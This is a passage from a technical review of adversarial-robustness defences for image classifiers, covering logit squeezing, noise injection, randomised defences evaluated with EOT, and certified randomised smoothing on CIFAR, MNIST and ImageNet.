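On CIFAR-100, the best squeezed network kept 30.91% accuracy under PGD-20 and 26.00% under PGD-200, while an adversarially trained network kept 17.08% and 16.50%. The evidence for squeezing is limited because the baseline trained on attacks of only two steps and the test attacks used only cross-entropy loss. Squeezing also didn't save much time, taking 28.8 hours of training against 34.3. The saving was greater on CIFAR-10, where Shafahi and colleagues estimate that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training took as much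 computation as 640,000 ordinary updates, and the main squeezed network needed 160,000.

An accuracy of 40.94% would still be impressive for a network trained without adversarial examples, if no stronger attack could lower it much further.

### Outside attacks on similar networks

Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% accuracy under PGD-40 for an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing and noise, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Noise alone gave about 25%. On SVHN, clean logit pairing reached 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4% under a ten-step attack with a budget of 12/255.

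In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much stronger attacks. They trained their own networks with Gaussian noise, because Kannan and colleagues had not released any, and tested each on 1,000 images. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 it was 16/255, twice the usual limit. All figures are percentage accuracies under white-box PGD with cross-entropy.

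| Data set and training | One short run | One long run | Many long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing and noise | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing and noise | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing and noise | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing and noise | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

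On MNIST, the short run took 40 steps of 0.01 and the long run took 200 steps of nearly 0.2. The last column shows the long run with 10,000 restarts, or two million steps per image. On CIFAR-10, the short run took ten steps of 2/255 and the long run took 400 steps of 4/255, with 100 restarts in the last column.

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked 11 points better than adversarial training under the short attack, but it was five points worse under the strongest attack. The short attack's ten steps of 2/255 were also too few to cross a box 32/255 wide.

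The number of restarts mattered so much because squeezing and pairing had made the loss around each image bumpy. A PGD run climbs the nearest bump and stops, so its result depends on where it starts. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single MNIST images. For some images, only a small share of the runs pushed the loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Above that level, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more probable and the model misclassifies the image.

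Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. Under SPSA, the squeezed networks kept 54.1% accuracy on MNIST and 13.6% on CIFAR-10, far more than under the strongest PGD attack. SPSA was therefore no substitute for restarts, and an evaluator who relied on it to detect gradient masking would have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

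These tests do not cover Shafahi and colleagues' own networks, but the two teams' initial MNIST results are similar. With a squeezing strength of 0.5 and noise of σ = 0.5, Shafahi and colleagues measured 72.44% accuracy under PGD-40, and Mosbach and colleagues measured 70.6% before their stronger attacks reduced it to 5.0%. It would be surprising if Shafahi and colleagues' network resisted the same attacks.

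The comparison is looser for CIFAR-10 because Shafahi and colleagues used a much wider network and about twice as much noise, and tested with half the budget. Their network might keep much of its 40.94% or lose most of it under a search with many long runs.

### When pairing includes adversarial examples

Kannan and colleagues' main proposal, adversarial logit pairing, trains the network to give similar logits to a clean image and an attacked version of it:

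$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(z(x_i),z(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

J is the loss of adversarial training on a batch of m images, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of xᵢ, and D measures the difference between their logits. On ImageNet, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks at 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. The attacks ran for at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that each tried to produce one particular wrong class.

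In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a released ImageNet network with PGD. Raising the number of steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered the network's accuracy a lot. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen class 98.6% of the time. Accuracy was 0.1% when any wrong class counted as success. PGD needed more steps than on an ordinary network but found almost as many adversarial examples.

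Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in their own paper came from different, unreleased networks. The 0.6% therefore does not directly refute the 27.9%, but a result that depends on unavailable networks deserves little weight.

Engstrom and colleagues point to two ways the method departs from the min-max problem. Its training loss includes clean images, and its training attacks aim at a particular wrong class instead of maximizing the loss.

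Adversarial logit pairing did better in Mosbach and colleagues' tests on small images. A version that used attacked images only for the pairing term kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST under an attack with 10,000 restarts, about the same as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7%, versus 6.7% to 7.3% for two versions of adversarial training. Clean logit pairing, which pairs clean images with each other, kept 4.1% on MNIST and 0.0% on CIFAR-10. On these two data sets, pairing gave lasting protection only when the pairs included adversarial examples.

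### Bounded activations

An earlier proposal changed the network's units instead of its logits. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat combined Gaussian noise in training with a ReLU that has a ceiling:

$$f(u)=\min\big(\max(0,u),\,t\big).$$

A normal ReLU passes on any positive value in full, so a disturbance can grow from layer to layer. The ceiling t limits each unit's output. Below the ceiling, the slope is 1, so many small disturbances can still add up. Above it, the slope is zero, so a gradient attack may miss useful directions even if the adversarial examples remain.

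Carlini and Wagner replied the same year with *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Engstrom and colleagues cite it among the attacks that invalidated earlier defences.

*Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) proposed training on noisy natural images, with a network that softly rounds its values, as a less compute-intensive alternative to PGD training. Tianhang Zheng withdrew the paper nine days after it appeared, so it should not count as evidence for noise training.

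### Noise inside the network

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, add Gaussian noise to the signals in a network's first layer during training and remove it for testing. They do not draw random samples. They calculate approximately how the noise spreads through the layers, treating each logit as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the correct logit Y_k exceeds a rival Y_i is then

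$$P(Y_k>Y_i)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_i^2}}\right).$$

Training raises this probability for every rival and keeps the means close to their targets. The fraction resembles the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap, because a steep network would turn the same first-layer noise into a wider spread of logits. But Arous and colleagues state that the spread depends only on the strength of the injected noise, not on the weights. If their program follows that rule, making the network less steep does not lower the training loss.

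Their tests cannot settle whether the method works. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with white-box PGD. Accuracy rose with stronger training noise, but they do not give the number of PGD steps or report a test with restarts or another loss.

Arous and colleagues claim that their method is about as robust as adversarial training, but their results directly compare the two only on clean accuracy, which falls for both as the training perturbations grow. They note that this experiment was not meant as a quantitative comparison. Their method improves on an undefended network under an unspecified PGD attack, but this does not show that it matches adversarial training.

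### Features from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, so it has trained on noisy images at every strength from faint to overwhelming. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, use such a model as the main part of a classifier. They add noise to the image,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

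where x₀ is the original image, ε here is random noise rather than the attack budget, and ᾱ_t falls as t rises. They then run the frozen diffusion model on x_t and read out the signals of one of its internal blocks. Only a small final part, the head, learns to classify these signals. It is either a single linear layer or an attention layer, which can weigh parts of the input against each other.

The table compares some of these classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer that received standard training. Values are in per cent. APGD is PGD with an adaptive step size.

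| Classifier | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 97.88 | 52.04 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear head, t = 10 | 81.00 | 81.27 | 60.64 | 59.55 | 4.00 |
| Linear head, t = 30 | 77.00 | 77.35 | 49.19 | 40.93 | 5.00 |
| Attention head, t = 50 | 81.00 | 80.96 | 34.05 | 33.40 | 46.00 |
| Attention head, t = 90 | 73.00 | 73.79 | 39.43 | 44.38 | 56.00 |

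The 56% accuracy under AutoAttack that Yagoda and colleagues highlight can't be a reliable estimate of robustness. AutoAttack includes APGD, so on the same images and with the same settings it should never give a higher accuracy than APGD alone. The AutoAttack scores are whole numbers, so they probably come from a small set of test images, and different settings could also explain part of the gap between the two results. The same classifier scored 36.94% under BIM, an iterative form of FGSM, so its robust accuracy is probably no higher than about 37% at the budget they used.

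The paper does not state the perturbation budget, so its results cannot be compared with results at 8/255. The PGD-10 column does not help either. That attack did not reduce the diffusion classifiers' accuracy, and it left the undefended transformer at 52.04% accuracy, although PGD-20 reduced it to almost zero. Ten more steps are unlikely to explain such a difference, so the two attacks probably also differed in other settings.

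The model also draws fresh noise for every prediction, and Yagoda and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over several draws, so PGD and APGD may both have been weaker attacks than they appear. The linear heads' accuracy of 4% to 5% under AutoAttack fits that explanation, since AutoAttack does not rely on gradients alone.

Yagoda and colleagues present the method as a low-compute option and acknowledge that both its clean and its robust accuracy remain below those of the best adversarially trained networks.

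### Noise with one gradient step

Noise has a clearer benefit in methods that also attack the network during training. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, start from adversarial training with FGSM, which needs only one extra gradient per image. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting FGSM. Their method, N-FGSM, adds strong noise before the gradient step:

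$$x_{\text{aug}}=x+\eta,\qquad x'=x_{\text{aug}}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_{\text{aug}}}L(\theta,x_{\text{aug}},y)\big).$$

Each entry of η is a random number between −2ε and 2ε, and α normally equals ε. The program does not project the result back into the box.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8. The noise might raise it to 111, and a positive gradient then moves it to 119. Projection would bring it back to 108, the same value it would have reached from the noise alone, so the gradient step would have made no difference. Leaving out the projection keeps the step's full effect. De Jorge and colleagues found that projecting back into the box reduced robustness, and reduced it more when the noise was stronger.

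Neither the noise nor the gradient step works without the other. Training with the gradient step but no noise caused catastrophic overfitting and zero robust accuracy at every large step size tested. Noise alone gave no significant robustness against larger attacks. With noise up to ε and a step of 1.25ε, a CIFAR-10 network kept 49.68% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD-50 with ten restarts. Raising the step to 1.5ε without adding more noise reduced that accuracy to zero.

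On ImageNet, noise helped only at the largest budget. Accuracies are percentages under the same attack. RS-FGSM is an earlier method that starts from weaker noise and does project back into the box.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21 | 25.86 | 0.08 |
| RS-FGSM | 36.86 | 25.12 | 16.49 |
| N-FGSM | 38.07 | 26.28 | 17.12 |

The noise seems to keep the loss surface smooth, so one gradient step remains a good guide to the harmful direction throughout training. Here the noise stabilises adversarial training, whereas Panda and Roy's learned noise added a small gain on CIFAR-10 when combined with training that already used PGD.

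N-FGSM does not fully replace multi-step training either. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, adversarial training with ten PGD steps produced more robust models with similar clean accuracy, and the gap in robustness widened as the perturbation budget grew. However, the PGD training examples took ten times as much computation to generate.

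## Does adding noise at prediction time help?

A network that adds fresh noise at every prediction gives PGD unreliable gradients, so its accuracy under a plain attack can look high. But an attacker can average out much of the noise, and stronger attacks have reduced one such defence's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Randomised smoothing uses prediction noise to give mathematical guarantees for some of a classifier's predictions.

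### Averaging noisy gradients

A randomised network applies a random operation t, such as adding noise to the image or to its own weights, and draws a new t each time it runs. The attacker's gradient therefore depends on the draw. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so how much the randomness weakens the attack depends on how often a draw gives the wrong sign.

Suppose one pixel's gradient entry averages 0.01 over all draws, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the entries follow a bell curve, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time. The average of 20 draws has a standard deviation of 0.011, so it has the right sign 81% of the time. The average of 100 draws has the right sign 98% of the time.

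Expectation over transformation (EOT) applies this averaging at every step of the attack. It works because, as Athalye and colleagues note, the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\, f(t(x))=\mathbb E_t\,\nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

The attacker cannot average over every possible draw, so he takes n of them and estimates the gradient of the loss as

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,t_i(x),\,y).$$

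The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of ĝ. The strength of the attack depends on the number of steps and the number of draws per step. Twenty steps with 20 draws each take 400 gradient computations, compared with 20 for PGD-20 on a network without randomness. "PGD-20" is an incomplete description of a test on a randomised network because it omits the number of draws. Extra steps can partly replace extra draws, because small steps in random wrong directions tend to cancel.

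The number of draws an attack needs varies greatly between defences. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered a randomised defence's accuracy by about six points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell 6.34 points between 10 and 20 draws and was still falling at the end. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain beyond 10 draws. It also tested attacks with the networks' randomness switched off, which is a useful extra test because it gives the attacker stable gradients.

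*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found that EOT was no stronger than standard PGD against its defence, and concludes that single-draw gradients were already reliable. Gradient attacks also lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did. An evaluator can choose the number of draws by doubling it until accuracy stops falling.

### One prediction or many

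The result also depends on how the tester classifies the finished image. If an adversarial image fools the network on 30% of noise draws, a single prediction will be correct 70% of the time. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of fooling the network at least once. A majority vote over many draws will almost always classify this image correctly.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore argues that a fair test should average both the network's predictions and the attacker's gradients over many random draws. Evaluations at the time typically used either one draw or 10 to 30, but the paper's own defence needed about 150 for stable predictions. Averaging reduces errors from unlucky draws, but it also means the attacker faces a nearly deterministic classifier.

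*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a related criticism of EOT. It compares EOT to a transfer attack, because EOT optimises an image against the average network but the image is tested on a new random draw. In the paper's measurements, EOT gradients matched the gradient for a particular draw only slightly better than gradients from another draw did. A defence that survives EOT may therefore have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

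### Noise on the output

Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, proposed two defences that use output noise. One adds Gaussian noise to the class probabilities at prediction time. Its purpose is to stop black-box attackers who estimate each gradient entry from two queries:

$$g_i\approx\frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where eᵢ changes only pixel value i. With h = 0.0001, even slight noise overwhelms the estimate. If the attacker uses the probability itself as the loss, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 produces a typical error of about 71 in the slope.

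On 100 ImageNet images, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the success of one query-based attack from 100% to 2%. The attack estimates gradients by dividing the difference between two outputs by a tiny number, which amplifies any noise in them. A white-box attacker avoids this division by computing gradients with backpropagation. Park and colleagues found that a white-box attacker could overcome the noise by averaging 10 to 100 samples.

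For white-box attacks, they proposed a different method, which adds very strong noise (σ = 100) to the logits during training and none at prediction time. EOT therefore has no noise to average over, and the test depends on ordinary PGD. The table gives percentage accuracy for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the margin loss.

| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss |
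|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Output noise | 94.38 | 88.07 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.30 | 47.95 | 48.61 |
| Adversarial training and output noise | 88.92 | 82.03 | 42.09 |

Park and colleagues give the perturbation budget as 0.8 but say they follow Mądry and colleagues' settings, so the budget was probably 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

With output noise, switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowers accuracy from 88.07% to zero. Park and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy attack gets stuck in a local maximum. Their analysis of the training method points to another likely cause. The difference between two noisy logits has a standard deviation of about 141, so the network can keep its training loss low only by making the correct logit larger than the others by hundreds. Gaps that large can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to exactly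 zero, as happened on Atzmon and colleagues' network, but an attack can still use the margin loss.

This cannot have happened on every image, because the average cross-entropy loss rose gradually in their example attack. Accuracy also fell six points from its clean value, so the attack must have worked on some images.

Adding output noise to adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack by 34 points but lowered it from 47.95% to 42.09% under the more damaging of the two attacks. The narrower ResNet showed the same pattern, and its accuracy fell from 44.27% to 39.62%. Park and colleagues describe the two methods as offsetting each other's weaknesses, which is true for clean accuracy but not for robustness in these tests.

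### Learned noise inside the layers

*Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI) keeps its noise at prediction time. In the main version, each weight w becomes

$$\tilde w=w+\alpha\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2),$$

where s is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer. The program draws η afresh at each prediction and learns a separate strength α for each layer, starting from 0.25.

Under ordinary training, the learned noise scale α fell below 0.01 in every layer of a ResNet-20. Gradient descent almost removed the noise because the noise made the training images harder to classify. The network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-7 at 8/255 was 0.00%, so learning the noise scale gave no protection by itself.

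PNI therefore trains on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples, and keeps the noise on while generating the PGD examples. With this training, the noise stayed fairly strong in a few of the early layers. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD-7, separating the effects of adversarial training and noise.

| Network | Adversarial training alone | PNI | Same PNI network, noise off for testing |
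|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1 | 49.1 | 43.8 |

On ResNet-20, PNI scored almost seven points higher than adversarial training alone. With the noise turned off at test time, the same network scored more than seven points lower than adversarial training alone. Only on ResNet-56 were the noise-trained weights slightly better without noise than adversarial training alone. Most of PNI's advantage therefore depends on noise at test time.

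Noise at prediction time may help because the weights have adapted to it and work best with it, or because it weakens the attack. *Parametric Noise Injection* argues against the second reason. Accuracy stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps and was still above the baseline at 100, and PNI showed none of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs. But these tests did not average gradients over random draws of the noise.

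Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, tested PNI against EOT with 80 draws per step, and it kept 48.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They do not name the network used in that test, but their ResNet-18 with PNI had 49.42% accuracy under ordinary PGD-7. If it was the same network, EOT lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This result favours PNI, and it comes from researchers who were promoting a rival method.

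A later test was much less favourable. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, point out that EOT finds a better gradient at one image but gives little information about the loss nearby. If the loss surface is rough, even an accurate gradient can be a poor guide for the next step. They therefore averaged the gradients at several copies of the current image, each with small random changes. The next table shows their results for ten-step attacks at 8/255 on a retrained ResNet-18 with PNI.

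| Attack | Gradients per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 50.6% |
| PGD with 16 draws (EOT) | 16 | 49.1% |
| PGD with 16 nearby images | 16 | 48.7% |
| PGD with 16 nearby images and 16 draws for each | 256 | 34.8% |

With 100 steps, plain PGD lowered PNI's accuracy to 31.4%, and the combined attack lowered it to 13.7% using 25,600 gradient computations per image. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried draws alone and nearby images alone, with up to 32 of each, and neither matched the combination. They did not report EOT alone with 256 draws, so the combined attack may do more damage partly because it uses more gradients.

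The 31.4% is hard to reconcile with the original finding that PNI's accuracy levelled off after 40 steps. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained every randomised network and warn that their versions may not match the published accuracies, so a weaker copy could explain some of the difference. Jeddi and colleagues' method similarly scored 53.34% in their own 80-draw test but 18.2% under the 100-step combined attack. Testing a randomised network against EOT with many draws is therefore not enough to establish that it is robust.

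### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A defence from 2024 called "Ensemble everything everywhere" claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training. Its designers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combined three ideas:

1. The program makes copies of the image at several resolutions and adds noise both before and after enlarging each copy to full size. Other random changes alter the contrast and colours.
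2. Small classifiers read the signals at several layers of the network, so there are several sets of logits for each image.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines them. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer now gives it. The final score for a class is its third-highest remaining value, so one or two layers cannot decide the answer alone.

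When an attacker started from a blank image and altered it to make the defended network predict "cat", without any limit on the size of the change, the result looked somewhat like a cat. This also seemed reassuring, because many robust networks behave this way.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on 100 images from each data set. The table gives the defence's average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. Each row from "Transfer" to "More steps" adds to the attack in the row above.

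| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD was more effective than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps partly averaged out the noise. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when the attacker made adversarial images on a copy of the defence that used a simple mean instead of CrossMax, then tested them on the full defence. CrossMax selects only a few values from all the layers, so its gradient is a poor guide for making adversarial images. The attacker can use the modified copy because the images only need to fool the real defence.

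The strongest version of their PGD attack used up to 400 steps and 100 draws per step, or 40,000 gradient computations per image. In a separate test with APGD, using many draws was crucial, but using more than 100 brought no consistent improvement. With only 100 images, the sampling error is several points, which is far too small to explain a fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the original evaluation by giving the network a new final layer, trained so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of images, so it missed the adversarial examples near the other 40%.

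Zhang and colleagues' own first report also contained a serious error. Each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so perturbations could grow to ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and for the corrected version Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program. The final accuracies are above zero but far below what the designers had claimed.

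### What a vote over noisy images can guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a change randomised smoothing can withstand, whatever the attack. A base classifier f labels the noisy copies, and the smoothed classifier g returns its most frequent answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

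Suppose there are two classes and f gives class A for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g answers A for every image within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. The formula is the half-space relation between error rate and distance, but here it gives a guarantee for a base classifier of any shape.

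An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The vote changes only if A's share falls to one half. In their proof, Cohen and colleagues consider all base classifiers that give A for a share p of the original cloud, and ask which would lose the most votes for A after this move.

The move makes some points more likely and others less likely, and the ratio grows steadily in the direction of δ. The worst possible base classifier therefore has all its errors at the far end of that direction, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, since that leaves exactly a share p on A's side. After the move, A's share is

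$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This share exceeds one half when δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds for all of them. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

For example, with σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p = 0.9 and 0.58 when p = 0.99. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures more of the image and tends to lower p.

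The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, and noise augmentation helps it do that. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least a given radius. The radius is measured in the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute pixel changes. For an older method that uses Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than a bell curve does, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 10.6% without noise augmentation and 55.7% with it. Noise training that does little against PGD can therefore be very useful as part of a smoothed classifier.

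### The gap at 8/255

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running f on many noisy copies and using a value that is low enough to be safe at a chosen confidence level. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the true p might be slightly below 1. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is

$$p=0.001^{1/100000}\approx 0.99993.$$

With σ = 0.25, this gives a maximum radius of about 0.95, or about 4.4/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The usual L∞ budget allows a change of 8/255 in every value, which has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so smoothing at this σ cannot certify that budget for any image.

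Stronger noise could in principle cover the full 1.74. The lower limit on p would have to be about 0.99975 at σ = 0.5, or about 0.96 at σ = 1. Few images are likely to reach these values when the noise hides much of their content.

In general, a Euclidean radius R guarantees an L∞ budget of only

$$\varepsilon=\frac{R}{\sqrt n}$$

for an image with n pixel values, because the corners of the L∞ box are √n times as far away as the centres of its faces. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the best possible radius if p and σ are all that is known about f. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same p would change its vote. A cleverer calculation from the same information cannot extend the guarantee to a larger box.

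The next table gives their ImageNet results. The last column converts each radius to an L∞ budget for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

| Euclidean radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

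A full 8/255 change to such a photograph has a length of 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table.

However, higher resolution need not make the L∞ guarantee worse. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images keep their content under stronger noise. Enlarging an image from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 turns each pixel into 16, and averaging those 16 reduces independent noise to a quarter. The network could then handle four times the σ, which would make both R and √n four times as large as before, so the guaranteed change per pixel value would stay the same.

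Cohen and colleagues call certification methods like theirs conservative, because they can fail to certify an image even if no adversarial example exists within the radius. The certificate must hold for the most vulnerable base classifier with the same p, and the real one may be far less vulnerable. Sampling also lowers the estimate of p, which shrinks the certified radius further. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is an upper limit. The 0.95 limit for CIFAR-10 does not imply that an attack at 8/255 would succeed. For a linear base classifier, though, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, so some attack just beyond it succeeds.

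The guarantee applies to g, not to f, so a noise-trained network that classifies each image once, without the vote, has no such certificate. Certifying one image with 100,000 samples requires running the network 100,000 times.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report methods with higher certified accuracy or less computation, but their results use different norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) reports the following percentages for CIFAR-10.

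| Method | L1 radius 0.5 | L1 radius 1.5 | L1 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, earlier method | 60.4 | 24.1 | 7.1 |
| Uniform noise, earlier method | 69.8 | 50.3 | 29.2 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 84.3 | 80.2 | 76.1 |

The new method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates how noise passes through it. This makes certification nearly ten times as fast, but a guarantee for the approximation covers the real network only if the calculation allows for the approximation's error. The unusually small fall in accuracy between radii 0.5 and 3.0 makes it important to check whether it does. These radii are also small by L∞ standards. An L1 radius of 3.0 would let an attacker turn three pixel values from black to white, but if the change is spread evenly over a whole CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by only about 0.25/255.

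In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy before classification. If the model estimates the noise incorrectly, the cleaned image can differ from those the classifier was trained on, especially when the noise is strong. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.25 from 89.8% for the best earlier method to 92.0%. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, that radius allows a change of about 0.045 per pixel, compared with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

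*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level σ between images, because weak noise gives better accuracy at small radii and strong noise is necessary for large ones. It uses σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. In the paper's results, the method performs well across a range of radii that no single fixed level could match. Its standard tests use 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. In ordinary smoothing, that reduction would lower the maximum radius at σ = 0.25 from about 0.95 to 0.80.
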